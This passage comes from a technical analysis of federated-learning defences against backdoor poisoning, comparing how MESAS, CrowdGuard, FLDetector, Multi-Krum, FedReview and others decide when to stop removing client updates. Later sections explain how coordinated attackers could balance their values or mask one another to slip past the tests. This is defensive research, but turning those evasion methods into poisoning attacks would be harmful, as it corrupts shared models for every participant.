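The tests show only that the values are lopsided. To choose which updates to remove, MESAS uses agglomerative clustering. Each value starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only two remain.

In the example, neighbouring values join first, forming separate clusters of honest clients, milder attackers and crude attackers. The last step joins the honest clients to the milder attackers, because the gap between those two clusters (1.05 to 1.60, or 0.55) is smaller than the gap between the milder and crude attackers (1.65 to 3.00, or 1.35). Krauß and Dmitrienko don't specify how to measure the distance between clusters with several members, but the usual choices (nearest members, farthest members, the average over all pairs, and Ward's method, which keeps the variance within clusters small) all give the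 same result here.

The server keeps the larger cluster, again because of the majority assumption, and marks the smaller one. The first pass therefore removes the three crude attackers. All nine attackers made the lists differ, but the test result does not affect how many clients the clustering selects.

A real pass does this for all six measurements, each taken for the whole model and for every layer. If a network has 18 layers, that makes 6 × 19 = 114 sets of values and 456 checks. The server goes through every set with the same clients and removes the marked ones only at the end of the pass. In pseudocode:

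```
remaining = all clients in the round
repeat:
    marked = empty set
    for each measurement, for the whole model and for each layer:
        v = the values of this measurement for the remaining clients
        m = median(v)
        above = [x - m for x in v if x > m]
        below = [m - x for x in v if x < m]

        attack = t_test(above, below)             < level
              or levene_test(above, below)        < level
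              or kolmogorov_smirnov(above, below) < level
              or any x in v is more than 3 standard deviations from mean(v)

        if attack:
            split v into two clusters (agglomerative)
            add the clients in the smaller cluster to marked

    remove marked from remaining
until marked is empty
average the updates of the remaining clients
```

Removing the smaller cluster from each measurement lets one pass catch different kinds of attack. If crude attackers stand out by the length of their updates and milder ones by their largest single change, the same pass can remove both groups. However, this weakens the safeguard of removing only smaller clusters. Each contains at most half of the clients, but clusters from different measurements can contain different clients, so one pass can remove more than half of all clients.

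### Passes two and three

After removing the crude attackers, the server repeats the procedure on the remaining 17 values. The median is now 1.03. Eight honest clients are below it, at distances of 0.01 to 0.08. Two honest clients are above it, at 0.01 and 0.02, along with the six attackers, at 0.57 to 0.62.

This time the t-test is significant, with $t \approx 4.24$ and a p-value of about 0.0008. The evidence is stronger than in the first pass even though the means, now 0.450 and 0.045, are closer together, because the three crude attackers had raised the variance of their list even more than its mean. Removing them cut the difference between the means by about half and its standard error by more than half.

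The clustering separates the six attackers from the eleven honest clients, and the server removes the six attackers. In the third pass the median is 1.00, and both lists contain the distances 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The lists are identical and no value is more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the loop ends.

| Check | Pass 1 (20 clients) | Pass 2 (17 clients) | Pass 3 (11 clients) |
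|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 0.0012 | **0.0008** | 1 |
| Levene's test, centred on the median | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Levene's test, centred on the mean | **0.00003** | 0.00105 | 1 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | **0.0002** | 0.019 | 1 |
| Values beyond three standard deviations | none | none | none |
| Clients removed | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The entries for the three tests are p-values, and those in bold are below 0.001. The result of each pass depends on one or two of the checks, and these differ between passes, which is a good reason to run several.

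The second pass also depends on which t-test the server uses. Student's version, which both MESAS and CrowdGuard cite, assumes the two lists are equally spread out, and these lists are not. Welch's version drops that assumption and gives a p-value of about 0.004. With Welch's test, the loop would have stopped after one removal and left six attackers in the average.

### The same round at a stricter level

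For IID data, which most of their experiments use, Krauß and Dmitrienko set the significance level at 0.0001. At that level, neither the t-test (p = 0.0012) nor the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (p = 0.0002) is significant in the first pass, and the three-standard-deviation check still finds nothing, so the outcome of the pass depends on Levene's test.

If the server centres Levene's test on the mean, the p-value of 0.00003 is low enough that the server removes the three crude attackers. The lowest p-value in the second pass is 0.0008, which is too high, so the loop stops with six attackers and eleven honest clients remaining. If the server centres the test on the median, no check is significant in the first pass, so the loop stops without removing any of the nine attackers.

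Krauß and Dmitrienko name Levene's test without specifying the centre. Anyone who reimplements MESAS with standard software will probably get the median, which is the default in SciPy and in the R functions *LeveneTest* and *levene.test*.

The test's name is also confusing. *CrowdGuard* calls it an F-test but says in a footnote that it means Levene's test. Dmitrienko (2023), in the conference slides *Confronting Adaptive Attackers in Federated Learning*, also lists an F-test for MESAS. Strictly, an F-test of variances divides one variance by the other. In the first pass that ratio is about 590, and the p-value is less than one in a billion. A server that ran this test would remove all nine attackers even at a significance level of 0.0001. It would also raise many more false alarms, because the F-test is highly sensitive to non-normal data, and distances from a median are not normally distributed.

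The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has a more basic problem at this level. With an even number of clients, the two middle values are equally far from the median, so the two lists always have the same smallest distance and $D$ cannot reach 1. With 20 clients, $D$ cannot exceed 0.9 and the exact p-value cannot fall below 0.0002, so no attack can make the exact test significant at 0.0001 in the first pass. If Krauß and Dmitrienko used the exact version, their successes on IID data must have begun with one of the other three checks.

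The example shows that two servers following the same description can end the same round with very different averages. It doesn't show that MESAS would miss these attackers in practice, because the example uses a single measurement, whereas the real defence uses six for every layer and needs only one significant result to continue. In most of the published tests on IID data, backdoor accuracy with MESAS was below 4%. One exception was a test with a smaller network, SqueezeNet, where it was 10.8% with MESAS and 10.3% with no defence. P-values as small as those in the example are also less exact than they look, because each list has only ten values. According to SciPy's documentation, the standard calculation for Levene's test is an approximation suited to large samples, and repeatedly reshuffling the data is a suggested alternative for small ones.

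### Why the test comes before the clustering

After the third pass, only the eleven honest clients are left, and they don't form distinct groups. An algorithm set to form two clusters would still split them, and the server would discard the smaller cluster, which could contain one to five clients. On the next pass, the algorithm would split the remaining clients again. The significance tests prevent this by allowing the server to conclude that there is nothing to remove.

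Krauß and Dmitrienko make the same criticism of defences that rely on clustering alone, which they say discard many honest clients in rounds without an attack. Dmitrienko's slides illustrate a related difficulty. When the models form several groups, a group that stands apart may contain either a second backdoor or honest clients with unusual data, and the clustering looks the same in both cases.

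Clustering can produce a small group of updates to remove when there are few attackers. *CrowdGuard* rejects the simpler method of discarding everything on one side of the median, because the median always splits the clients into equal halves. If only two of 20 clients were attackers, the server would discard at least eight honest updates to remove them.

The best direct evidence that testing first protects honest clients comes from an attack-free experiment in *CrowdGuard*. All 20 clients were honest, but 40% of them held mainly images of the same class, so their models could have formed a separate cluster. CrowdGuard removed none of them. The final pass of a successful MESAS run provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. In the basic pixel-trigger test, for example, the loop stopped with all eleven honest clients still in the round. These results are encouraging, but they come from a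 few favourable rounds and don't show how often the tests give false alarms in general.

*CrowdGuard* also compares its loop with Auror, an older defence that clusters the updates once and treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. When most honest clients held images of different classes, Auror removed no models, poisoned or honest, and backdoor accuracy was 80%, the same as with no defence. The paper presents this as showing the advantage of repeated removal, but the evidence is weak because a defence that removes nothing on its first attempt will probably not do better on a second attempt with the same measurement.

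### How CrowdGuard runs the loop

CrowdGuard also tests, clusters and removes in that order, but each client's enclave runs this sequence separately to produce that client's votes. The server removes nothing until it has combined the votes.

The tests also use a different input, the first principal component of the models' score tables, which is the weighted combination that varies most between models. In the experiments, this component accounted for over 65% of the variation in the tables, and usually more than 80%. Adding the second component would have accounted for only slightly more, and the tests work on only one dimension.

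CrowdGuard recalculates this component in every pass, using only the remaining models. A client's measurement can therefore change from one pass to the next, whereas in MESAS a client's measurements stay the same throughout the round and only the median and the spread around it change. While crude attackers are present, the combination that varies most is likely to be the one that sets them apart. Once they are removed, the weights can shift to whatever distinguishes the milder attackers.

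The client runs the whole loop twice, once with scores based on Euclidean distance and once with scores based on cosine distance. It votes against any model removed in either run. MESAS runs a single loop and uses every measurement in each pass.

CrowdGuard uses the same four checks as MESAS and adds a fifth, based on the boxplot. A boxplot marks the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the data. A value usually counts as an outlier if it lies beyond the quartiles by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. In the 20-client example, the quartiles are about 1.00 and 1.63, so the upper limit is about 2.6, and the check flags all three crude attackers. It works where the three-standard-deviation check fails because three extreme values out of 20 barely affect the quartiles.

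*CrowdGuard* explains what each test is for differently. The boxplot is meant to catch single outliers, and the three-standard-deviation rule is meant to work better when there are several outliers at increasing distances from the mean. That can be true if one outlier is far beyond the rest, but the boxplot is the better check when the attackers have similar values, as in the example.

CrowdGuard uses a significance level of 0.01 for all its tests, whatever the distribution of the data, which is a hundred times the level MESAS uses for IID data. At this level, in the 20-client example, the t-test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would both be significant in the first pass, and the t-test would be significant again in the second. The loop would end with the eleven honest clients however Levene's test was centred. A lower level ends the loop sooner and leaves more attackers in. *CrowdGuard*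 mistakenly states the reverse, linking higher levels to missed attackers and lower ones to the removal of honest models.

In CrowdGuard's standard test, with nine attackers among 20 clients, a round took three passes. The loop removed models in the first two and found nothing significant in the third. The attackers did not form a single cluster, even though all nine had planted the same backdoor by the same method. With 100 clients, 40 of them attackers, the loop removed models in three passes and found nothing significant in the fourth. CrowdGuard also limits how many models a client may reject, so the loop can stop while a test is still significant.

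## The rules that end the loop

MESAS and CrowdGuard end the loop when their tests find nothing, but many removal defences run no tests. Some stop when no client lies beyond a threshold, or when the updates seem to form a single group. Others remove a number of clients chosen by the operator or estimated by the defence. These rules differ most in a clean round, where the right number of removals is zero. Some rules always remove at least one client, even if they handle nine attackers perfectly.

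### No test is significant

MESAS continues until none of its checks finds evidence of an attack, on any measurement of the whole model or of any layer. The server doesn't need to know the number of attackers, provided they are a minority, but the operator has to choose the significance level. Krauß and Dmitrienko use three levels:

- 0.0001 for IID data
- 0.001 when each client has more images of some classes than of others, but the imbalance is similar across clients
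- 0.03 when clients can differ in any way, and some may have no images at all of certain classes

The significance level is 300 times higher for the most varied data than for IID data, even though unusual honest clients would seem to call for more caution. The likely reason is that honest clients' values spread out around the median when their data varies, so a poisoned group no longer produces a tiny p-value and a strict level would end the loop at once.

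At the higher level, the loop probably removes some honest clients. In one test with very varied data, MESAS cut backdoor accuracy from 77.4% to 2.4%, and main-task accuracy was 37.5%. Averaging exactly the eleven honest updates would have given 12.7% backdoor accuracy and 32.5% main-task accuracy, so the loop must have ended with a different set of clients, most likely a subset of the honest ones.

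Choosing among the three levels requires knowing how the data vary across clients, which the server cannot see. Krauß and Dmitrienko leave automating this choice to future work. They also suggest a compromise that uses less strict tests to remove clients, then clipping or noise to weaken any attackers who remain.

MESAS should stop after the first pass in a clean round, and Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that its tests identify such rounds well enough for the server to run it every round. The three-standard-deviation check gives reason to doubt this. It has no p-value, so a stricter significance level does not affect it. If 20 honest clients' values follow a normal distribution, at least one value lies beyond the limit in between 1% and 2% of cases. With 114 sets of values, that comes to one or two false alarms per clean round. Such an alarm is almost impossible among eleven clients, because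 one extreme value raises the standard deviation too much. The successful final passes in MESAS's experiments had eleven honest clients left, so they are weak evidence about a clean round of 20.

### A limit near half the clients

CrowdGuard applies the same rule, but a client's enclave also stops once it has rejected about half of the models. With 20 models, it stops at the tenth rejection. If at most nine clients are attackers, at least one of those ten rejections must be a mistake.

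The *CrowdGuard* paper introduces the limit to prevent obvious false positives in a small number of experiments, and concedes that it could leave attackers in. For example, if the first passes reject six of nine attackers and four honest clients, the limit ends the loop with the other three attackers' models still accepted. The paper argues that poisoned models lie further from the median than honest ones, so the loop removes them first. If so, the limit does no harm, because all the attackers are gone before it applies. But an attacker whose model lies closer to the median than the most outlying honest models would benefit from the limit.

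The limit is also looser than it sounds. In the paper's pseudocode, an enclave that crosses it reinstates one model from the latest batch and then stops. If it has rejected six models and the next pass marks six more, it rejects 11 of the 20 in total. The count restarts at zero for the second run of the loop, and the client votes against every model that either run rejected.

In its test with 20 honest clients, CrowdGuard removed none. Its voting system helps prevent wrongful removals because one client's false alarm has no effect unless the most common list of votes includes it.

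FedMAST, described by Subramanian and colleagues, has a different safeguard against removing too many clients. When a round looks suspicious and too few updates pass the checks, the server keeps the previous global model. This loses the round's training but prevents a handful of doubtful updates from determining the next model.

### No client lies beyond the threshold

In Adaptive Federated Averaging, the method of Muñoz-González and colleagues, the server averages the remaining models and measures how similar each one is to that average. It then compares the mean of these similarities with their median, without using a significance test. Bad clients can shift the mean much more than the median, so the server looks for them on the side of the median where the mean lies.

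Let $s_k$ be client $k$'s similarity, $\tilde s$ the median, $\bar s$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The server removes client $k$ if

$$s_k<\tilde s-\xi\sigma \quad\text{when } \bar s<\tilde s, \qquad\qquad s_k>\tilde s+\xi\sigma \quad\text{when } \bar s\ge\tilde s$$

The loop ends after the first pass that removes nobody. After every other pass, the server recalculates the average and the similarities, and raises $\xi$ by a fixed step to limit false removals. (The paper's prose prints the second inequality as "<", which would discard almost everyone. Its Algorithm 1 has the correct sign.)

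The operator has to choose the starting value of $\xi$ and the step, but doesn't need to know the number of attackers. As an example, the rule can be applied with $\xi$ starting at 2 and growing by 0.5 to the 20 clients from the earlier example, where eleven honest clients have values around 1.00, six attackers have values around 1.6 and three have values around 3.0.

In the first pass, the median is 1.045 and the standard deviation is 0.70, so the threshold is 2.44 and the server removes the three crude attackers. In the second pass, the median is 1.03 and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.30. With $\xi$ at 2.5, the threshold is 1.78. The highest remaining value is 1.65, so the loop stops and six attackers remain in the average.

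The widening caused this failure. Had $\xi$ stayed at 2, the second threshold would have been about 1.63, and the later passes would have removed all six attackers a few at a time. The example may make the method look slightly worse than it is, because it keeps the clients' values fixed. In the real method, removing the crude attackers also changes the average that the server compares the other clients with, which might make the milder attackers stand out more.

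Widening the threshold makes it less likely that one removal leads to another. Each removal shrinks the standard deviation, so with a constant $\xi$ the threshold moves inwards and can reach the next honest client. If honest values follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them lie more than two standard deviations above the centre, so in a clean round of 20 clients the first pass would remove somebody at least a third of the time. A growing $\xi$ also guarantees a fairly early end. No value among 20 can lie five standard deviations from the median, so with these settings the seventh pass can't remove anyone.

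Checking only one side of the median can also stop the loop too soon. Imagine 15 honest clients with values very close to 0, four attackers at +1 and one at −3. The mean is slightly above the median, so the server checks only high values. Its threshold is 1.61, which the four attackers don't reach. The loop ends on its first pass, although the attacker at −3 is more than three and a half standard deviations below the median. Attackers who coordinate could arrange this.

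The rule does not limit how far the final average can be from the honest clients' average, whereas such a limit has been proved for the spectral filter, which also stops at a threshold. Muñoz-González and colleagues rely instead on later rounds, in which the server gives less weight to clients it has removed before and eventually blocks them.

### The scores form one cluster

A server can avoid splitting clients into two groups in a round with no poisoned clients by first checking whether one group describes the data well enough. FLDetector, a defence from 2022, makes this check using a score based on each client's history.

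The server begins by predicting the client's next update from its last one. In the notation of *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), the prediction for client $i$ in round $t$ is

$$\hat g_i^{\,t}=g_i^{\,t-1}+\hat H^t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_i^{\,t-1}$ is the client's previous update and $w_t-w_{t-1}$ is the latest change in the global model. The matrix $\hat H^t$ estimates how much an honest update should change when the global model moves. The server measures the distance between the predicted and actual updates, then divides it by the sum of all clients' distances in that round. The client's suspicion score is the average of this normalized distance over the last several rounds. *FedSECA* (2024), which reimplements FLDetector for comparison, averages over ten rounds.

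FLDetector then estimates the number of clusters in the scores in four steps, using the gap statistic, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2001.

1. Add up the squared distances of all the scores from their mean, and call the total $W_1$. Then split the scores into two clusters and add up the squared distances from each cluster's own mean, which gives $W_2$. Larger numbers of clusters work the same way.
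2. Since $W_2$ is smaller than $W_1$ for almost any data, a decrease alone proves nothing. Generate $B$ sets of random values, each as numerous as the scores and spread evenly over the same range, and calculate the same totals for them.
3. For each number of clusters $k$, compare the random sets with the real scores:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W_k^{(b)}-\log W_k$$

4. Choose the smallest $k$ for which $\mathrm{Gap}(k)\ge \mathrm{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ allows for random variation among the generated sets.

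If the suspicion scores form one cluster, the server keeps every client. Otherwise, it splits the scores into two clusters and keeps the clients in the one with the lower average, so it does not have to assume that the larger cluster is honest.

The server in effect checks whether splitting the scores helps much more than it would for evenly spread values. Cutting an even spread in half divides the total by about four. The eleven honest values in the example also give a factor of 4.0, so they count as one cluster. Adding the six milder attackers raises the factor to 120, which clearly indicates two groups. With all 20 clients, however, the factor is only 6.4, because the crude attackers mask the division between the milder ones and the honest clients. Even if the rule reports more than one cluster, the best two-way split removes only the three crude attackers. FLDetector makes one such split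 per training round, so the six milder attackers remain until at least the next round.

Bell-shaped scores should rarely cause false alarms, because splitting them reduces the total less than threefold. Even so, FLDetector discarded 5% of honest updates in Dao and colleagues' attack-free test.

FLDetector also needs more information than the other rules described so far. Krauß and Dmitrienko point out that it has to store past updates and needs a warm-up phase before it can remove anyone. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that FLDetector cannot recognise the first malicious updates from a client that was previously honest. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), it often failed to identify the attackers accurately, which the paper attributes to non-IID data. Neither detection failure comes from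 the gap statistic, because no method of counting clusters can find the attackers if the scores don't separate them from honest clients.

Other defences choose between one cluster and two in simpler ways. *FedSV* (2025) scores clients by their Shapley values, which measure how much each one contributes to the group's result. It adds a fixed penalty for each cluster, so a second cluster has to improve the fit by more than the penalty. Unlike the gap statistic, which depends on ratios, a fixed penalty depends on the scale of the scores. With squared distances, dividing every score by ten would make the improvement a hundred times smaller. A penalty that works for one task may therefore never allow a removal in another.

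FedMAST accepts a split only if both clusters contain at least two clients and one cluster's centre is at least 1.5 times as far from the historical norm as the other's. A lone attacker can't form a cluster under this rule, so only FedMAST's other checks can catch it.

The server in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) starts with a threshold at the mean of the scores. It averages the scores on each side, moves the threshold to the midpoint of the two averages, and repeats until the threshold stops moving. In the 20-client example, the threshold starts at 1.49 and settles at 1.55, which separates all nine attackers from the eleven honest clients without a second pass. If there were 20 honest clients with evenly spaced scores, the same procedure would discard ten of them. The paper proposes a check for this case, which compares the means and standard deviations of the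 two clusters, but in its experiments the server always accepts the split.

### A set number of clients has gone

The simplest rule is to remove a fixed number of clients, $m$, and stop. If there are $a$ attackers and the server ranks the clients correctly, this rule misses $a-m$ attackers when $m$ is too small and discards $m-a$ honest clients when $m$ is too large. In the 20-client example, discarding the nine values furthest from the median removes all the attackers and no honest clients. In a round with no attackers, the same rule discards nine honest clients, whatever their updates look like.

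Multi-Krum keeps a preset number of updates. Bulyan (2018) repeatedly applies a rule such as Krum, each time moving one update into a selected group. Selection stops when the group has $n-2f$ updates, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the assumed number of attackers. Bulyan then trims extreme values of each parameter within the group. It requires at least $4f+3$ clients, so with 20 clients it can allow for at most four attackers.

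Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, tested Multi-Krum without attackers. Its accuracy was lower than that of plain averaging by 3.8 percentage points on shopping records, 1.6 and 7.5 on two datasets of handwritten characters, and 1.8 on CIFAR-10. Removal may not explain the whole loss, because Multi-Krum also lost accuracy in Dao and colleagues' clean test, where it removed no clients.

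*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) still removes a fixed number of clients. It defends a system in which clients train only a short prompt for a large image model and leave the model itself unchanged. Each client also sends the server embeddings, lists of numbers that the model produces from the client's images. A detector trained beforehand on a public dataset labels each embedding clean or poisoned. The server removes the $m$ clients with the most embeddings labeled poisoned, where $m$ is the known or assumed maximum number of attackers.

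This reduced backdoor accuracy on aircraft photographs from 93.9% to 7.6% when a quarter of the clients were malicious. Khan and colleagues considered removing only clients whose share of poisoned labels exceeded a threshold, but preferred ranking because it avoids tuning the threshold. However, ranking removes $m$ clients even if the detector finds no poisoned embeddings.

Muñoz-González and colleagues make a similar objection to Zeno, a defence that keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked clients and so throws away useful updates when there are few or no bad clients.

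A fixed percentage can do even more damage if the server applies it repeatedly. Tabatabai, Mohammed and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Federated Learning to Exclude Clients with Poisoned Data*, divide the clients at random into groups, each of which trains a different kind of model for several rounds. The server compares each client's predictions on a set of unlabelled images it holds with those of the group's shared model. It expels a set percentage of every group, choosing the clients whose predictions agree least. It then dissolves the worst group, moves the survivors to the best one, and repeats these steps until one group is left.

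The number of groups therefore determines how many times the server expels clients. With eight groups, there are seven expulsions. If each expulsion removes 10% of the remaining clients, about 48% are left at the end, and if each removes 20%, only about 21% are left. This happens whether or not anyone has attacked. Tabatabai and colleagues regard part of this loss as useful because it removes clients with poor data and reduces communication. But the server decides when to stop expelling clients without using any evidence about how many attackers remain.

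### The server estimates the number first

FedReview, the defence by Zheng and colleagues, also removes a set number of clients, but works out the number afresh in every round. The server sends the updates to reviewers, who are clients not training in that round. Each reviewer applies every update to the global model and measures the loss, or prediction error, on its own data. It then takes the median loss $\mu$ and calculates a spread that extreme values can't inflate:

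$$\sigma=\sqrt{\mathrm{median}\big((\mathrm{loss}_i-\mu)^2\big)}$$

Each reviewer counts the losses above $\mu+\sigma$ and ranks the updates from worst to best. The server takes the median of the reviewers' counts, so a dishonest minority can't push the number beyond the range of honest estimates. It then records a vote against that many of the worst updates in each reviewer's ranking and removes the updates with the most votes. This method requires no past updates and no data on the server. But reviewers see other clients' updates, which creates the privacy problem that CrowdGuard's enclaves are meant to solve.

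The estimate is exactly right in the 20-client example if the values are treated as losses. The median is 1.045, and $\sigma$ is about 0.09 because half the values lie within about 0.09 of the median. The threshold is 1.135, and nine values exceed it. The crude attackers don't mask the milder ones because they barely affect $\sigma$.

The same formula overcounts attackers in a clean round. By construction, about half of the losses lie within $\sigma$ of the median. If honest losses are symmetrical, about a quarter lie above $\mu+\sigma$, however similar the clients are. With 20 honest clients the reviewer counts five suspects, and with ten it counts two. Most of the experiments used ten clients per round, 20% of them malicious on average, so the estimate for a clean round would have been about the usual number of attackers.

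These false removals did little harm in the tests. Without an attack, FedReview's accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below plain averaging to 0.25 points above it across four datasets. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gains to dropping low-quality honest updates. When malicious clients sent the average update reversed and multiplied by five, FedReview reached 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% without a defence. However, the server could not use its count of suspicious clients to end a repeated loop, because about a quarter of the remaining clients would look suspicious on every pass and the loop would continue until very few were left.

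*Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) estimates the number of malicious clients by assuming that honest and malicious clients' scores follow two separate normal distributions, then finding the dividing point that makes the observed scores most likely. This suits rounds in which the number of attackers varies. But two fitted curves will match almost any data better than one, so without a penalty for the second curve, the method will tend to find attackers even in rounds that have none.

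### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the 20-client example, which has nine attackers. The FLDetector entry treats the example's values as suspicion scores, and the fixed-number entry assumes that the operator has chosen nine.

| Defence | The server stops removing when | What it needs in advance | Attackers removed, of 9 | With no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESAS | No check finds evidence of an attack | A significance level suited to the data | 9 at a level of 0.001; 0 or 3 at 0.0001 | Keeps everyone unless a check gives a false alarm |
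| CrowdGuard | No check finds evidence, or about half the models have gone | Secure hardware; a level of 0.01 | 9 | Removed nobody in its one such test |
| Adaptive Federated Averaging | No client lies beyond a widening threshold | A starting threshold and a step | 3, starting at 2 and widening by 0.5 | Keeps everyone unless an honest client lies beyond the threshold |
| FLDetector | The scores form one cluster, or it has made one split | Each client's past updates | At most 3 with the best two-way split | Discarded 5% of honest updates in one test |
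| Multi-Krum, SABRE-FL | A fixed number has gone | The number of attackers, or an upper limit | 9 | Discards 9 honest clients |
| FedReview | An estimated number has gone | Reviewers with data of their own | 9 | Discards about 5 honest clients if losses are symmetrical |

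## When a non-significant test is a good reason to stop

MESAS and CrowdGuard stop removing clients when their tests are non-significant. This is justified only if the tests would probably have been significant with attackers still in the round. That probability depends on where the attackers' values lie, how many clients remain, and which clients the loop has already removed.

### A test for lopsided values

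In both defences, the null hypothesis is only that distances above and below the median come from the same distribution. To conclude from symmetric values that the clients are honest, the server has to assume that honest values are symmetric and that poisoned ones are not, and either assumption can be wrong.

The t-test shows most clearly what symmetry means here. When the number of clients is even, the difference between the means of the two lists is

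$$\bar a-\bar b=2(\bar v-\tilde v)$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean of the original values and $\tilde v$ is their median. In the 20-client example from earlier sections, the mean is 1.49 and the median 1.045, which gives the difference of 0.89 in the first pass. The t-test therefore asks whether the mean and the median are further apart than chance would explain. If honest values have a mean that differs from their median, a large enough round will produce a significant result without any attacker.

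Update lengths are a likely case. They can't be negative, but on non-IID data a few clients with unusual datasets may return very long updates. MIN, the smallest change to any parameter, is probably skewed even on IID data, because the smallest of many independent positive numbers tends to follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a long upper tail. For 20 honest clients with exponentially distributed values, $t$ would typically be about 1.9 and the p-value about 0.07, which is unremarkable. For 100 honest clients, $t$ would be about 4.3 and the p-value about 0.00005, low enough for MESAS to report an attack even at its strictest significance level. Krauß and Dmitrienko never had more than 20 clients in a round, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

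CrowdGuard's way of scoring models is asymmetric. A model whose hidden-layer output has moved three times as far as that of the validating client's own model scores +4, while one that has not moved scores −1. This may have little effect in practice, since in the test with 100 clients the loop ended with all 60 honest clients in the round and no significant result at the 0.01 level.

Attackers can also satisfy the null hypothesis. Suppose twelve honest clients have values very close to 1, four attackers have 0.5 and another four have 1.5. The two lists of distances match, so none of the three tests is significant. The attackers are only 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the fourth check does not flag them, and the loop ends on its first pass with all eight attackers still in the average. The attackers' effects on the model need not cancel out, because a long update and a short one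 can carry the same backdoor.

To exploit this against MESAS, attackers would have to balance one another on every measurement that reveals them, in every layer. That may be hard, but Krauß and Dmitrienko gave their adaptive attackers a different task. Those attackers tried to match honest clients' values and added a little noise so that their models would not be identical. CrowdGuard has some protection because it also uses a boxplot. In this example, both quartiles stay at about 1, and all eight attackers fall outside the boxplot's limits.

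Even when honest values are symmetric, the false alarm rate is higher than the significance level. The t-test treats the median as a known centre, but the server estimates it from the same clients. If the estimate is slightly too high, every distance below it grows and every distance above it shrinks. In a large round with normally distributed honest values, $t$ varies about 1.25 times as widely as the test assumes, and a level of 0.001 gives a false alarm in about 0.9% of cases. If honest values are spread evenly over a range, $t$ varies twice as widely and the rate is about 10%. The inflation is somewhat smaller with 20 clients, and neither defence corrects for it.

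### Hundreds of tests in every pass

For a network with 20 layers, MESAS takes six measurements of each layer and of the whole model, which gives 6 × 21 = 126 sets of values. It runs three significance tests on each set, or 378 per pass, and any one of them can trigger a removal.

If every null hypothesis is true and each test's false-alarm rate equals its significance level, the expected number of false alarms is 378 times that level. The table shows this number for the three levels that MESAS uses.

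| Significance level | Expected false alarms per pass | Chance of at least one, if the tests were independent | Highest possible chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 31% | 38% |
| 0.03 | 11 | 99.999% | 100% |

The expected number of false alarms is the sum of the tests' individual false-alarm rates, whether or not the tests are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm does depend on how the tests are related. If all 378 tests always gave the same result, then at a level of 0.03, 3% of clean rounds would have 378 false alarms each and the other 97% would have none. The average would still be about 11 per clean round.

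MESAS's tests are related, since three of them use the same two lists and a longer update tends to have a larger MAX. The true chance of a false alarm is therefore between the significance level and the last column, but nobody has published an estimate. The three-standard-deviation check has no level to adjust and adds false alarms of its own.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, this gives 0.05 / 378 ≈ 0.00013, close to the 0.0001 that MESAS uses for IID data. At 0.0001, the operator could expect about four false alarms from these tests in 100 clean rounds, or more if the estimated median inflates the number. At 0.03, the level MESAS uses for the most varied data, the loop would rarely stop on a clean round until it had removed many of the clients, if the tests were close to independent.

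Krauß and Dmitrienko claim that a server can run MESAS in every round. To support this, they trained a model for 100 rounds and applied the defence after each one. Main-task accuracy and backdoor accuracy stayed close to those of a run without an attack.

This is good evidence that MESAS keeps out the backdoor, but we can learn little from it about clean rounds, because the run with MESAS included attackers and the attack-free run was only a comparison. Accuracy is also a poor indicator of false removals on IID data, as the clean-label test showed.

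Krauß and Dmitrienko also argue that because the loop removes attackers gradually, it automatically tests smaller shares of attackers, down to zero. But when no attackers remain, only about eleven clients are left, too few to show what happens in a clean round of 20. They criticise the evaluation of BayBFed, another removal defence, for not testing a round in which every client is honest, but they don't report how many clients MESAS wrongly removes in such a round either.

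*CrowdGuard* reports one clean round without a false removal, but a defence that made false removals in half of all clean rounds would pass the same test half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that false removals occur in fewer than 5% of clean rounds would require 59 clean rounds in a row without one.

CrowdGuard does, however, have the advantage of running fewer tests. Each client runs the loop twice on a single set of values, so the first pass has six tests with p-values instead of 378. Even at a significance level of 0.01, these six tests produce an expected 0.06 false alarms per client. The boxplot raises the total considerably, because it marks about 0.7% of the values in a large normal sample as outliers. In a set of 20 values, the chance that it marks at least one is 13% or more. The voting should cancel these alarms unless many clients reject the same honest model.

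Adding a boxplot to MESAS would be much riskier. At a rate of 13%, about 16 of 126 sets of normally distributed values would produce a false alarm in every clean round.

### How attackers hide one another

Several attackers with similar values can mask one another by inflating the spread that the server uses to test them. If the attackers are identical, this inflation can be calculated exactly.

Suppose $k$ of $n$ clients have the value $a$ and all the others have 0. The mean is $ka/n$, so each attacker lies $a(n-k)/n$ above it. The standard deviation is $a\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n$. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

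$$\frac{a(n-k)/n}{a\sqrt{k(n-k)}/n}=\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

$a$ cancels out, so it makes no difference how extreme the attackers are. With 20 clients, one attacker can be at most 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, two can be at most 3.0, and three at most 2.4. Any variation among the honest clients reduces these distances. The three-standard-deviation check can therefore flag identical attackers only if they make up less than a tenth of the round.

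Measuring from the median, as Muñoz-González and colleagues do, works better. The median stays at 0 as long as the attackers are a minority, so their distance from it is $n/\sqrt{k(n-k)}$ standard deviations, which is always more than 2. If the honest clients hardly vary, identical attackers therefore cannot escape detection with a threshold of 2. With a threshold of 2.5, they can escape once they make up a fifth of the clients, which is another drawback of widening the threshold on each pass.

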